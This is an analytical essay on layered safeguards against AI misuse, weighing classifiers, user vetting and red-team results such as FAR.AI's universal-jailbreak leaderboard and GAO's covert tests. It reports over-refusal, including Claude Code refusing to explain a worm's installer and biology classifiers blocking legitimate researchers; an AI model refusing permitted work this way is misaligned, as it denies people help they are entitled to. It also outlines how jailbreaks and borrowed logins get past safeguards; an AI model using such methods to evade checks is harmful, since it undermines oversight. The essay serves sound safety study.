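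Commercial pressure is a less technical shared cause of failure. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up, often performance, to make a system safe. They list unwillingness to accept this loss among the conditions under which many safety techniques could fail. They studied ways to stop AI systems from causing harm of their own accord, not safeguards against misuse, and they conclude only tentatively that many failure conditions overlap. Still, a developer in a hurry to satisfy its customers could loosen its refusal training, classifiers and account rules at the same time.

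Identity checks and the layers that read text have to be beaten in different ways, so an attacker with a forged passport still needs a prompt that gets past the classifier. Even a mediocre identity check may therefore add more to a good classifier than a second good classifier would. The developer can undo this advantage by giving vetted customers looser classifiers, because a borrowed login then weakens both layers at once. Analysis of stored conversations is only partly independent of the classifier. It covers many requests at once, but it may share the classifier's blind spots if the same base model does the reading.

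### Attackers who clear every weak layer

Layers can also fail together when an attacker is skilled enough to get through all of them. OscarD argues that no amount of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software would keep out a state's hackers, who can use flaws that the software's makers don't know about. In a comment on OscarD's post, Chris Leong compared relying on such layers to placing six children in front of a tank and calling it defence in depth. For an attacker this capable, each extra weak layer adds very little difficulty.

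An attacker who gets past each weak layer 95 percent of the time will get past ten of them about 60 percent of the time, even if the layers fail independently. A single strong layer that stops him half the time is more effective than all ten. Weak layers work better against an attacker who gets past each one only 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, he will get past two of them 1 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a strong layer that stops him 95 percent of the time.

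The argument therefore depends on which attackers the developer is trying to stop. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) explains that American nuclear regulators settle this formally by specifying a "design basis threat", a number of attackers, with certain capabilities, whom sites must be able to defeat. The specified threat is larger for weapons facilities than for commercial power plants. Without such a specification, the percentage of attacks stopped means little, since guards who can reliably beat three armed men may have no chance against ten. An AI developer could likewise decide, for each kind of harm, how skilled an attacker its safeguards must withstand.

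OscarD made this argument with superhuman AI systems and powerful states in mind. Many people who try to misuse a hosted model are much less capable, and weak layers may stop them. A state's hackers may also gain less from a breach, because they can already do much of what they would ask the model to do. The argument matters more for misuse once an expert publishes a universal jailbreak that gets past every layer, because novices can then get past the weak layers too.

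Another commenter, zeshen, objected to the contrast itself, having never heard anyone in safety engineering present defence in depth as a choice between many leaky barriers and one sound one. Engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one may fail, which is no reason to accept weak barriers. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice between a few stronger layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

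Both points still hold after the exchange. Under the engineering rule, a developer shouldn't weaken its classifiers because it expects log analysis to catch what they miss, but the rule doesn't help it decide where to assign ten new engineers. Even OscarD thinks layers with a small chance of blocking an attack could be very valuable, provided that their failures are not closely correlated.

### Small teams and unequal layers

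Some reasons to concentrate are unrelated to shared failures. OscarD suggests that returns may increase at small scales, so an organisation with one full-time researcher to assign may do better to keep that person on a single layer. This is probably because each layer takes time to learn, and someone who splits the week between classifiers and account checks may never get far with either.

This argument may apply to a speciality within a large developer's safeguards staff, even though the staff as a whole is too big for it. If only two people at the company know enough virology to judge what a biology classifier should block, they should probably finish that work before helping to design customer vetting. Differences in skill can also favour spreading effort across layers, because a specialist in identity fraud may have little to contribute to a classifier, however urgently it needs work.

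Differences in cost-effectiveness are a stronger reason to concentrate, as long as they last. OscarD suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, putting more resources into faster vaccine testing and approval may have been more cost-effective than masks, distancing, contact tracing and lockdowns. He refers only to *initial* cost-effectiveness. With diminishing returns, the best layer may stop being the most cost-effective as spending on it grows, and by the halving rule the money should then go elsewhere.

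The comparison also depends on when each measure is available. Nobody could get a vaccine in the first months of the pandemic, so the other measures were the only protection. A developer is in a similar position if it can tighten its account rules this week but a much better classifier is months away. It might put most of its effort into the classifier and still need the weaker measure in the meantime.

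People may also choose minor layers to avoid a harder problem. OscarD worries that AI safety researchers could find the central problem, making a superintelligent system do what people intend, so hard that most of them don't really try to solve it and instead build many less consequential defences. A safeguards team could do the same. If nobody knows how to train a model that keeps refusing under pressure, the team may be tempted to add a fifth small filter because it is quick to build.

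### When another layer makes things worse

OscarD also argues that an extra layer can do harm as well as waste effort. More layers make the defences harder to think about as a whole, so a mistake in the developer's case for safety is more likely to go unnoticed. Layers can also interfere with one another and give attackers openings that no single layer had. He would therefore prefer one strong argument with easily checked steps to several vaguer ones, at least as evidence that a superintelligent system is safe. He concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may themselves contain a flaw.

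An engineer's rule in Marc's Blog (2019) gives a general condition for adding layers. It was written for computer systems that keep several copies of their data or services, and it requires that the complexity of redundancy not reduce availability by more than the redundancy adds. Another rule on the same list is that the system must reliably detect which components are working. This becomes harder for safeguards as the number of layers grows. If one classifier stops working and another blocks the same requests, nobody outside notices a difference, and the developer may believe it has two layers when it has one.

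The best-known version of the argument comes from nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this might happen.

Adding a component can make a system less reliable, because its failure can disable the others. In a passage in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan considers how many engines an airliner should have, and assumes that 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, disable all the other engines. If each engine has an unrealistic 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, a plane with one engine crashes 10 percent of the time. A second engine lowers this to 8.2 percent, but a third raises it to 11.5 percent, because there is one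 more engine whose failure could disable the rest. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Additional layers can also do harm, unlike in the earlier example of the two-percent floor, where they only stopped helping. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes cascading failures, where one component brings down another, from failures with a common external cause. Sagan worried that each new guard at a nuclear site might be working for the terrorists. An AI developer's team that reviews suspicious conversations poses a similar risk, because its members see the tricks that work and any of them could pass those tricks on.

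Sagan's next mechanism is shirking. People who know that others will check the same thing may check it less carefully. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. He suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem. At an AI company, the people who train the model to refuse could come to rely on the classifier team, and the classifier team on whoever reads the logs.

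The last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people offset an improvement in safety by taking more risk. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. The critical joint in the booster had two rubber seals, and managers who doubted the first in cold weather agreed to launch after an official reminded them of the second, but the cold stiffened both. A developer could make the same mistake by releasing a more dangerous model because it has several layers of safeguards, without checking whether they all share a weakness.

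Bunn replied that Sagan had shown only that extra guards could weaken security, not that they do. Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. Bunn changed one assumption: each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. If the guards otherwise act independently, the best force under Sagan's assumption has two guards and fails 16 percent of the time, while under Bunn's it has five and fails about 8 percent of the time. With a reduction of only 5 percent, a larger force becomes almost perfectly effective. Nobody had public data to show which assumption was right.

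Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought they would be more likely to fight in a force that could win. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people for every critical task, which limits what a traitor can do. But Bunn also reported evidence that some plants tired out their guards with longer hours, or cut background checks and training, when regulators ordered them to increase security quickly. A developer that doubles its safeguards staff in a month could make the same mistakes.

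Yellman thought that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* built Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force. When the site hired guards faster than it expanded its capacity to supervise them, more infiltrators got in and security fell. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but its results depend on assumed numbers. Its most useful suggestion for a developer is that a new layer needs supervision as well as staff.

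Extra layers also burden users, because wrong refusals accumulate when any one of several classifiers can block a request. Five classifiers that each block 1 percent of harmless requests will together block almost 5 percent if their mistakes are independent, and that same independence makes them effective against attackers. Norman adds that when security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers defeat it by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords. A biologist whose questions keep getting blocked might borrow a colleague's less restricted login, in which case the new classifier would have weakened the account checks.

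To make up for the lack of data, Bunn proposed learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site, and comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform. An AI developer can do this more cheaply than a nuclear plant. Its red team can run the same attacks with a layer switched on and then off, and count how many that layer alone stops. If it stops almost none, the developer has reason to look for a weakness the layers share before paying for another layer.

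## Should the strongest safeguards be reserved for the worst harms?

A developer can also concentrate its effort by subject. It keeps all its layers of safeguards but runs them at full strength only in the few domains where misuse could do the most damage, usually biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. It uses lighter safeguards everywhere else.

Some safeguards can't be reserved for the worst harms. Nobody knows at sign-up what a new user will ask about, so an identity check at that point covers every subject or none. Account bans also apply to all subjects. The choice matters most for classifiers, because each domain they cover needs its own rules, training examples and experts, and adds more wrong refusals.

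Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic also blocks a few AI-development tasks, such as designing specialised chips. Neither distillation nor chip design is among the worst harms in itself. Anthropic argues that whoever distils Fable 5 could release the copy without safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects the company from competitors.

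### How Fable 5 sorts requests about hacking

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, because a company's security team looks for flaws in its software to fix them and criminals look for the same flaws to break in. Anthropic therefore trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four classes of request. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

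| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, writing malware, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
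| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Requests in the prohibited class help attackers much more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques involved, such as evading detection, but it blocks these requests because the techniques could do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

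In the high-risk class, a hired tester and an intruder may type identical requests. They differ in who they are and whether they have the system owner's permission, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either.

The boundary between the two dual-use classes also moves as other companies release new models. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models can't find it, so the same request becomes low-risk once a widely available rival can find the flaw too. Anthropic therefore has to keep revising its classifiers.

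Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk class. Anthropic can widen or narrow that margin, but blocking a particular way around the safeguards can also disrupt harmless users. After Amazon researchers reported one in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block it, and the new classifier also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

These mistakes are less disruptive when blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, so the developer can accept a wider margin. But the substitute must remain too weak to give an attacker much help, or be guarded well enough to prevent it. This may become harder as developers replace their second-best models with better ones. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology questions to the newer Opus 5.

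### Ten thousand refusals for one attacker

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier will be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. If, hypothetically, one request in a million is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it receives. Even if it catches every harmful request, only about one in 10,000 blocked requests is harmful.

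Now suppose that 1 percent of all requests, including the harmful one, concern biology. If the classifier checks only these, it checks 10,000 requests per million and wrongly blocks about 100. This prevents 99 percent of the wrong refusals without making the classifier more accurate. But the classifier no longer checks other subjects, so an attacker may get through by making a biology question look like something else.

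The saving is smaller if the classifier makes more mistakes within biology. That is likely, because a harmless question about viruses resembles a dangerous one more than a cake recipe does. If the classifier blocks 20 percent of harmless biology requests, it refuses 2,000 of them for each harmful one. If it blocks every biology request, it refuses 10,000, as many as the classifier that checked every subject.

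Those 10,000 refusals would all go to people who ask about biology. A user refused once in a hundred requests can reword the question or ignore the refusal, but a biologist refused every time will probably stop using the model.

Whether so many refusals are worthwhile depends on how much harm they prevent. Let H be the harm averted by blocking a harmful request, c the cost of blocking a harmless one, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. Blocking it is worthwhile if

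p × H > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (H + c)

Suppose a wrong block costs the user $1, because the substitute's answer is slightly worse. If blocking a harmful biology request averts $10 million of expected damage, the developer should block any biology request with more than about a one in 10 million chance of being harmful. If blocking a request for help with a scam averts $500, the chance has to exceed about one in 500 to justify a block.

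This is a strong reason to guard domains unequally. At $1 each, 10,000 wrong blocks cost $10,000, which is little to pay to avert $10 million of damage but far too much to avert $500. The estimate of H should include only harm that the block averts, so it is lower if the attacker can get the same help from another model.

A wrong block can also cost much more than $1, particularly in cybersecurity. If one wrong block in 1,000 delays a repair that would have prevented a $100,000 break-in, the average cost per wrong block rises by $100, and 10,000 wrong blocks cost about $1 million. Too wide a margin can then reduce security overall, even if every block makes misuse harder.

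### Narrowing the biology classifier

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it expanded this coverage because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for this task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

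Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the next several weeks, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules.

The revised classifier, announced on August 7, 2026, reduced hand-overs for biology questions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. In the invented example, a reduction of that size would leave 1,500 wrong refusals for each harmful request instead of 10,000. Anthropic later described the 85 percent more narrowly, as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The change may therefore have helped the average working biologist much less than a patient trying to understand a blood test.

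An 85 percent reduction in blocks is good news only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the share of harmful requests that get through changed, and we need that number to weigh the convenience against the risk.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Better rules may not help much, because legitimate work can require dangerous steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The researchers who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know how to make their requests look like ordinary research.

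Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for software flaws but still not to write exploits for them. This policy change accounts for part of the 60 percent drop in blocks on harmless requests. A more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without helping attackers, but allowing searches for flaws lets attackers through along with harmless users. The change is therefore an improvement only if finding flaws helps defenders more. Anthropic thinks it usually does, because defenders can fix the flaws they find.

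However, Anthropic said in its account of the release that it had chosen a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Checking the user instead of the request

If a request doesn't reveal the user's intentions, the developer can ask for information about the user. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says effective screening often has to consider who is asking and what kind of target they have in mind. Vetted access does part of this screening in advance. Approved users get a model with looser safeguards, such as Mythos 5, while the strict safeguards still apply to everyone else.

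Defenders have good reason to want an alternative to blocking, because it can stop their own work. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When the newsletter's author asked Claude Code to explain the worm's installation script, it refused and pointed to Anthropic's vetting programme. The safeguards were those of an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Fable 5's rules class the study of malware as benign, but they describe how the classifiers should behave, which may differ from how they behave in practice. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate defensive work, and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

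Vetting can prevent many wrong refusals, but it also gives attackers another way in. Suppose a developer uses a classifier to block all biology requests from the public, and 1 percent of attackers get past it. The developer then exempts vetted users from the block, and its vetting approves 90 percent of honest users and 5 percent of attackers. If every user sends the same number of requests, the number of harmless requests blocked falls by 90 percent. But 5 percent of attackers now get in as approved users, and 1 percent of the rest still get past the classifier, so almost 6 percent succeed unless other safeguards stop the approved ones.

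Skilled attackers may be more likely than others to pass vetting. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials and change employers, and that legitimate organisations may employ someone who means harm. Careful manual vetting is also hard to scale.

For these reasons, approved users still face some limits. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, set out three tiers:

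| Tier | Main use | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

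Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. An organisation that exceeds the user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Someone could get around the vetting by borrowing or stealing a login, and the last two rules make that harder.

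Anthropic requires participants to let it store their conversations, but customers who already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic may therefore have no records to analyse after a breach on some of the accounts with the loosest classifiers.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to the rule that banks must verify the identity behind every account. An identity check gives investigators somewhere to start if a customer does harm, even though it doesn't show in advance what he will do.

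OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI later planned to extend Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions beyond the first testers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't check whether it chose them well.

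Vetting also gives developers power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The Frontier Model Forum worries that small organisations may lack the resources to meet strict requirements. Under Anthropic's rules, a smaller testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, and individuals can't apply for the tier that covers penetration testing.

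Anthropic began blocking biology requests well before it began vetting biologists for access. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it said that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme in the coming weeks, but by the release of Fable 5.1 in September it had enrolled only the first participants. Most professional biologists had to use weaker models in the meantime. A developer that plans to rely on vetting should therefore have the programme ready before it turns on a broad classifier.

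Developers can help defenders without giving them direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer submits code and receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. This removes much of the opportunity for jailbreaks. But the approach works only for tasks the developer can define in advance. A list of flaws in someone else's software would also still be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic's own scanning product is meant for code the customer owns.

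### When small harms add up

The main argument for concentrating on the worst harms is that they account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that misuse of a model in biology has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the same model helps scammers take $1,000 each from 100,000 people a year, those people lose $100 million. Halving the biological risk would save ten times as much, in expectation, as halving the scams.

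That conclusion depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the annual chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $10 million, a tenth of the loss from the scams. A developer can count reports of scams and correct its estimate, but it would learn little from years without a catastrophe about which of the two probabilities was right.

Ordinary crime also does a lot of harm in total. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, though this is hard to estimate, and that even attacks on single hospitals or schools can put lives at risk. If AI misuse raised that cost by 1 percent, the extra $5 billion would equal the expected annual loss from a trillion-dollar catastrophe that had a one in 200 chance of happening each year. Strong cybersecurity classifiers would prevent some of this harm, but Fable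 5's do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or hacking. Anthropic says other classifiers block some of the activities that the cybersecurity classifiers do not cover.

Developers disagree about which harms count among the worst. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's thresholds for severe cyber risk include widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a model that helps many novices a little with one that helps a single attacker cause enormous harm. A developer that looks only for the second kind of harm could miss the first, because no single case would seem serious enough.

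Even if the worst harms account for most of the expected loss at first, they needn't get all the effort. In the example with a $1 billion biological risk, four halvings reduce the expected loss to about $63 million. A fifth would save about $31 million, while halving the expected loss from scams for the first time would save $50 million and probably take less effort, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements there.

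Where safeguards are lighter, the developer can also rely more on containment. A scammer usually needs many messages and many victims to make much money, so a developer that notices the pattern early and closes his account can prevent most of the harm. Someone who needs only a few answers to cause a disaster may already have them by the time the developer notices. Wide safety margins therefore make most sense where a few answers could do great damage, and account monitoring where the damage builds up slowly.

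## How well do the preventive layers hold, and what do tests of them show?

In the summer of 2026, researchers working for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the security of AI systems, tested the safeguards of four leading AI models with the same 1,500 attacks. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains their method.

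The researchers wrote or collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them from public sources, into attacks that could carry any of these requests. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it obtained substantial help with at least three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on half of them.

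| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The attacker's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. But the domains where random attacks did best were nearly always those where the red-teamer's did best too. A developer can therefore use cheap random testing to find which safeguards need work, although the results will greatly understate how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

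Effort in one domain did not always carry over to the others. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. Strengthening the biology safeguards separately would explain this pattern, but the test can't show whether SpaceXAI did so.

The biology results are also the least certain, because the automated graders missed many successful attacks. The researchers checked the graders against human judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, and they missed 24 percent of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If they miss a third, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 percent on average, below the 75 percent threshold. The misses must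 have been uneven, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence that the safeguards held than a zero in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11 percent of real successes.

This problem matters less for the two strongest developers. The human check included 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and confirmed no successful attacks among them, so the graders probably missed very few.

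### What a score of zero proves

Suppose that each attack of a certain kind has a probability p of working. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, statisticians often set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

All 1,500 attacks failed, which puts the success rate below about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. That calculation treats the attacks as one random sample, but the red-teamer chose 500 of them deliberately. The 1,000 random attacks alone give an upper limit of 0.3 percent.

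Timm and colleagues calculate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3 percent of these worked on Fable 5, which would be consistent with the test, there would be roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks. If 100,000 people each tried one random combination, as many as 300 might succeed. The test shows that universal jailbreaks of this kind are rare on the two strongest models, but not that there are none.

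The $14,200 in the table comes from the same rule. If at most three in n attacks work, an attacker has to try at least n/3 of them on average, and the researchers estimated what that would cost. The figure therefore depends on the size of the test. If they had tried twice as many attacks and still found none that worked, the minimum would have roughly doubled with the same safeguards. The figure is also an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less, and it holds only if the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

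A score of zero also doesn't show that the safeguards would stop other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They expect such methods to be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards only a month before FAR.AI found none. The test also covered only the layers that shape or block an answer, not identity checks or bans.

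Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on several layers at Anthropic and OpenAI. For random attacks, they measured a rate of universal jailbreaks at least 20 times as high for Grok 4.5 as for the two strongest models, a difference of more than four halvings. But nobody has published what each company spent, and the models differ in many other ways, so a developer can't use the comparison to work out how much effort it takes to halve the rate.

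### What Anthropic's classifiers gained, and at what price

Anthropic has published the benefits and some of the drawbacks of one preventive layer, classifiers. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules, as Fable 5's biology classifier was.

The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic invited outsiders to try to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak.

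Anthropic's engineers then built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it. In tests with human attackers, it cut the number of successful attacks by more than half but used 50 percent more computing power. By then, halving the number again through computing power alone would have required a lot more of it, as one would expect with diminishing returns.

The engineers next redesigned the system so that a probe, a check that takes very little computing, screens all conversations and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe reuses calculations the model already makes while writing its answer. The whole system adds about 1 percent to the computing required. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, a rate 87 percent lower than the first generation's.

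Whether returns diminish depends on which resource one counts. Each increase in computing power for the same design added less protection than the last, while a few engineers working on a new design made the layer stronger and more than 20 times cheaper to run. A developer that considered only its computing bill might have moved its engineers to another layer just before they did their most useful work. But such research is hard to plan for, because nobody knows in advance whether a better design exists.

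Anthropic also found that the probe and the stronger classifier caught different attacks. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing pairs of defences for this reason. The result is encouraging because the probe reads the internal workings of the model it protects, so one might have expected the two to fail together.

Anthropic's red team spent over 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts, finding one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but hours are a better unit because the team made almost two attempts a minute, and many were probably small variations on the same idea. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every 570 hours or so. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person with the same skills, and a popular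 model has many more people than that trying to break it.

Some jailbreaks also make a model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic found that some lowered scores on a test of graduate-level science from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

### Four covert tests by government investigators

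The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used human testers and did not tell the developers about the tests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16, 2026, and released a month later, covers four tests from spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators randomly assigned two of four widely used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to a bomb scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards intervened on every platform, but each platform still gave the investigators usable information in less than 12 hours of testing.

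Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. Their first prompts, prepared from published sources, failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after they started improvising. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours.

GAO checked the results with outside experts and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions several errors, including inaccurate maps and a date when no event was scheduled. GAO assessed whether the information would help someone plan an attack and did not claim the attack would work.

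GAO got past the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the newest model behind either. At least three differences between the tests could explain this. GAO tested older models, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Its investigators could also respond to each answer, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and GAO's own fixed prompts had failed too. Finally, GAO needed only enough answers for one plan, and an attacker with a single project doesn't need a universal jailbreak to get those.

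GAO's results may also partly reflect lighter safeguards, because it asked about a conventional bomb and physical damage to the grid, which are mostly outside the domains where developers use their strongest classifiers.

A success rate per answer can be misleading, as OpenAI's response to GAO shows. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and, by Brinsa's account, found that three fell short of its current policies, which is a success rate of about 99 percent. But if each answer has a 0.9 percent chance of being harmful, someone who asks 325 questions has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The pass probabilities in the formula for expected harm must therefore describe a whole attempt at misuse, which may include hundreds of requests.

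FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI later gave the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which refused the prompts that had produced the three bad answers. This is weak evidence of improvement, because replaying old prompts is another fixed test and an attacker whom Astra refuses can try something else.

The companies had reasonable objections. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not measured what the investigators could have found without AI, so the tests don't show how much capability they gained from it. GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. It agreed that four tests were too few for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. If the tests are treated as a random sample, four successes out of four are compatible with any success rate above about 47 percent.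 Even a rate at the bottom of that range would be too high for a layer that a developer wants to rely on.

GAO concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that safeguards require continuous development. Each layer therefore needs some ongoing work, and a developer that stops that work after a good test result should expect the next group of testers to do better at getting past the safeguards.

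### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer still has to work out how much harm a given amount of red-team effort corresponds to. Clymer and colleagues show one way to do this in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. The example follows the five steps for evaluating safeguards recommended by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work. It covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for the strongest models would be within some novices' budgets.

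The developer first asks experts for a set of requests that represents what a novice would need. It then pays a red team to get the requests answered and records how many each member has completed after each hour. An answer earns partial credit if it is less helpful than an unrestricted model's.

Banning red-teamers would interrupt the experiment, so the developer lets them continue and adds time to their totals. To find out how much time to add, a second team tries to open new accounts after a ban. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The combined results give E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

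The developer then asks experts how many people attempt this kind of misuse each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how long people keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

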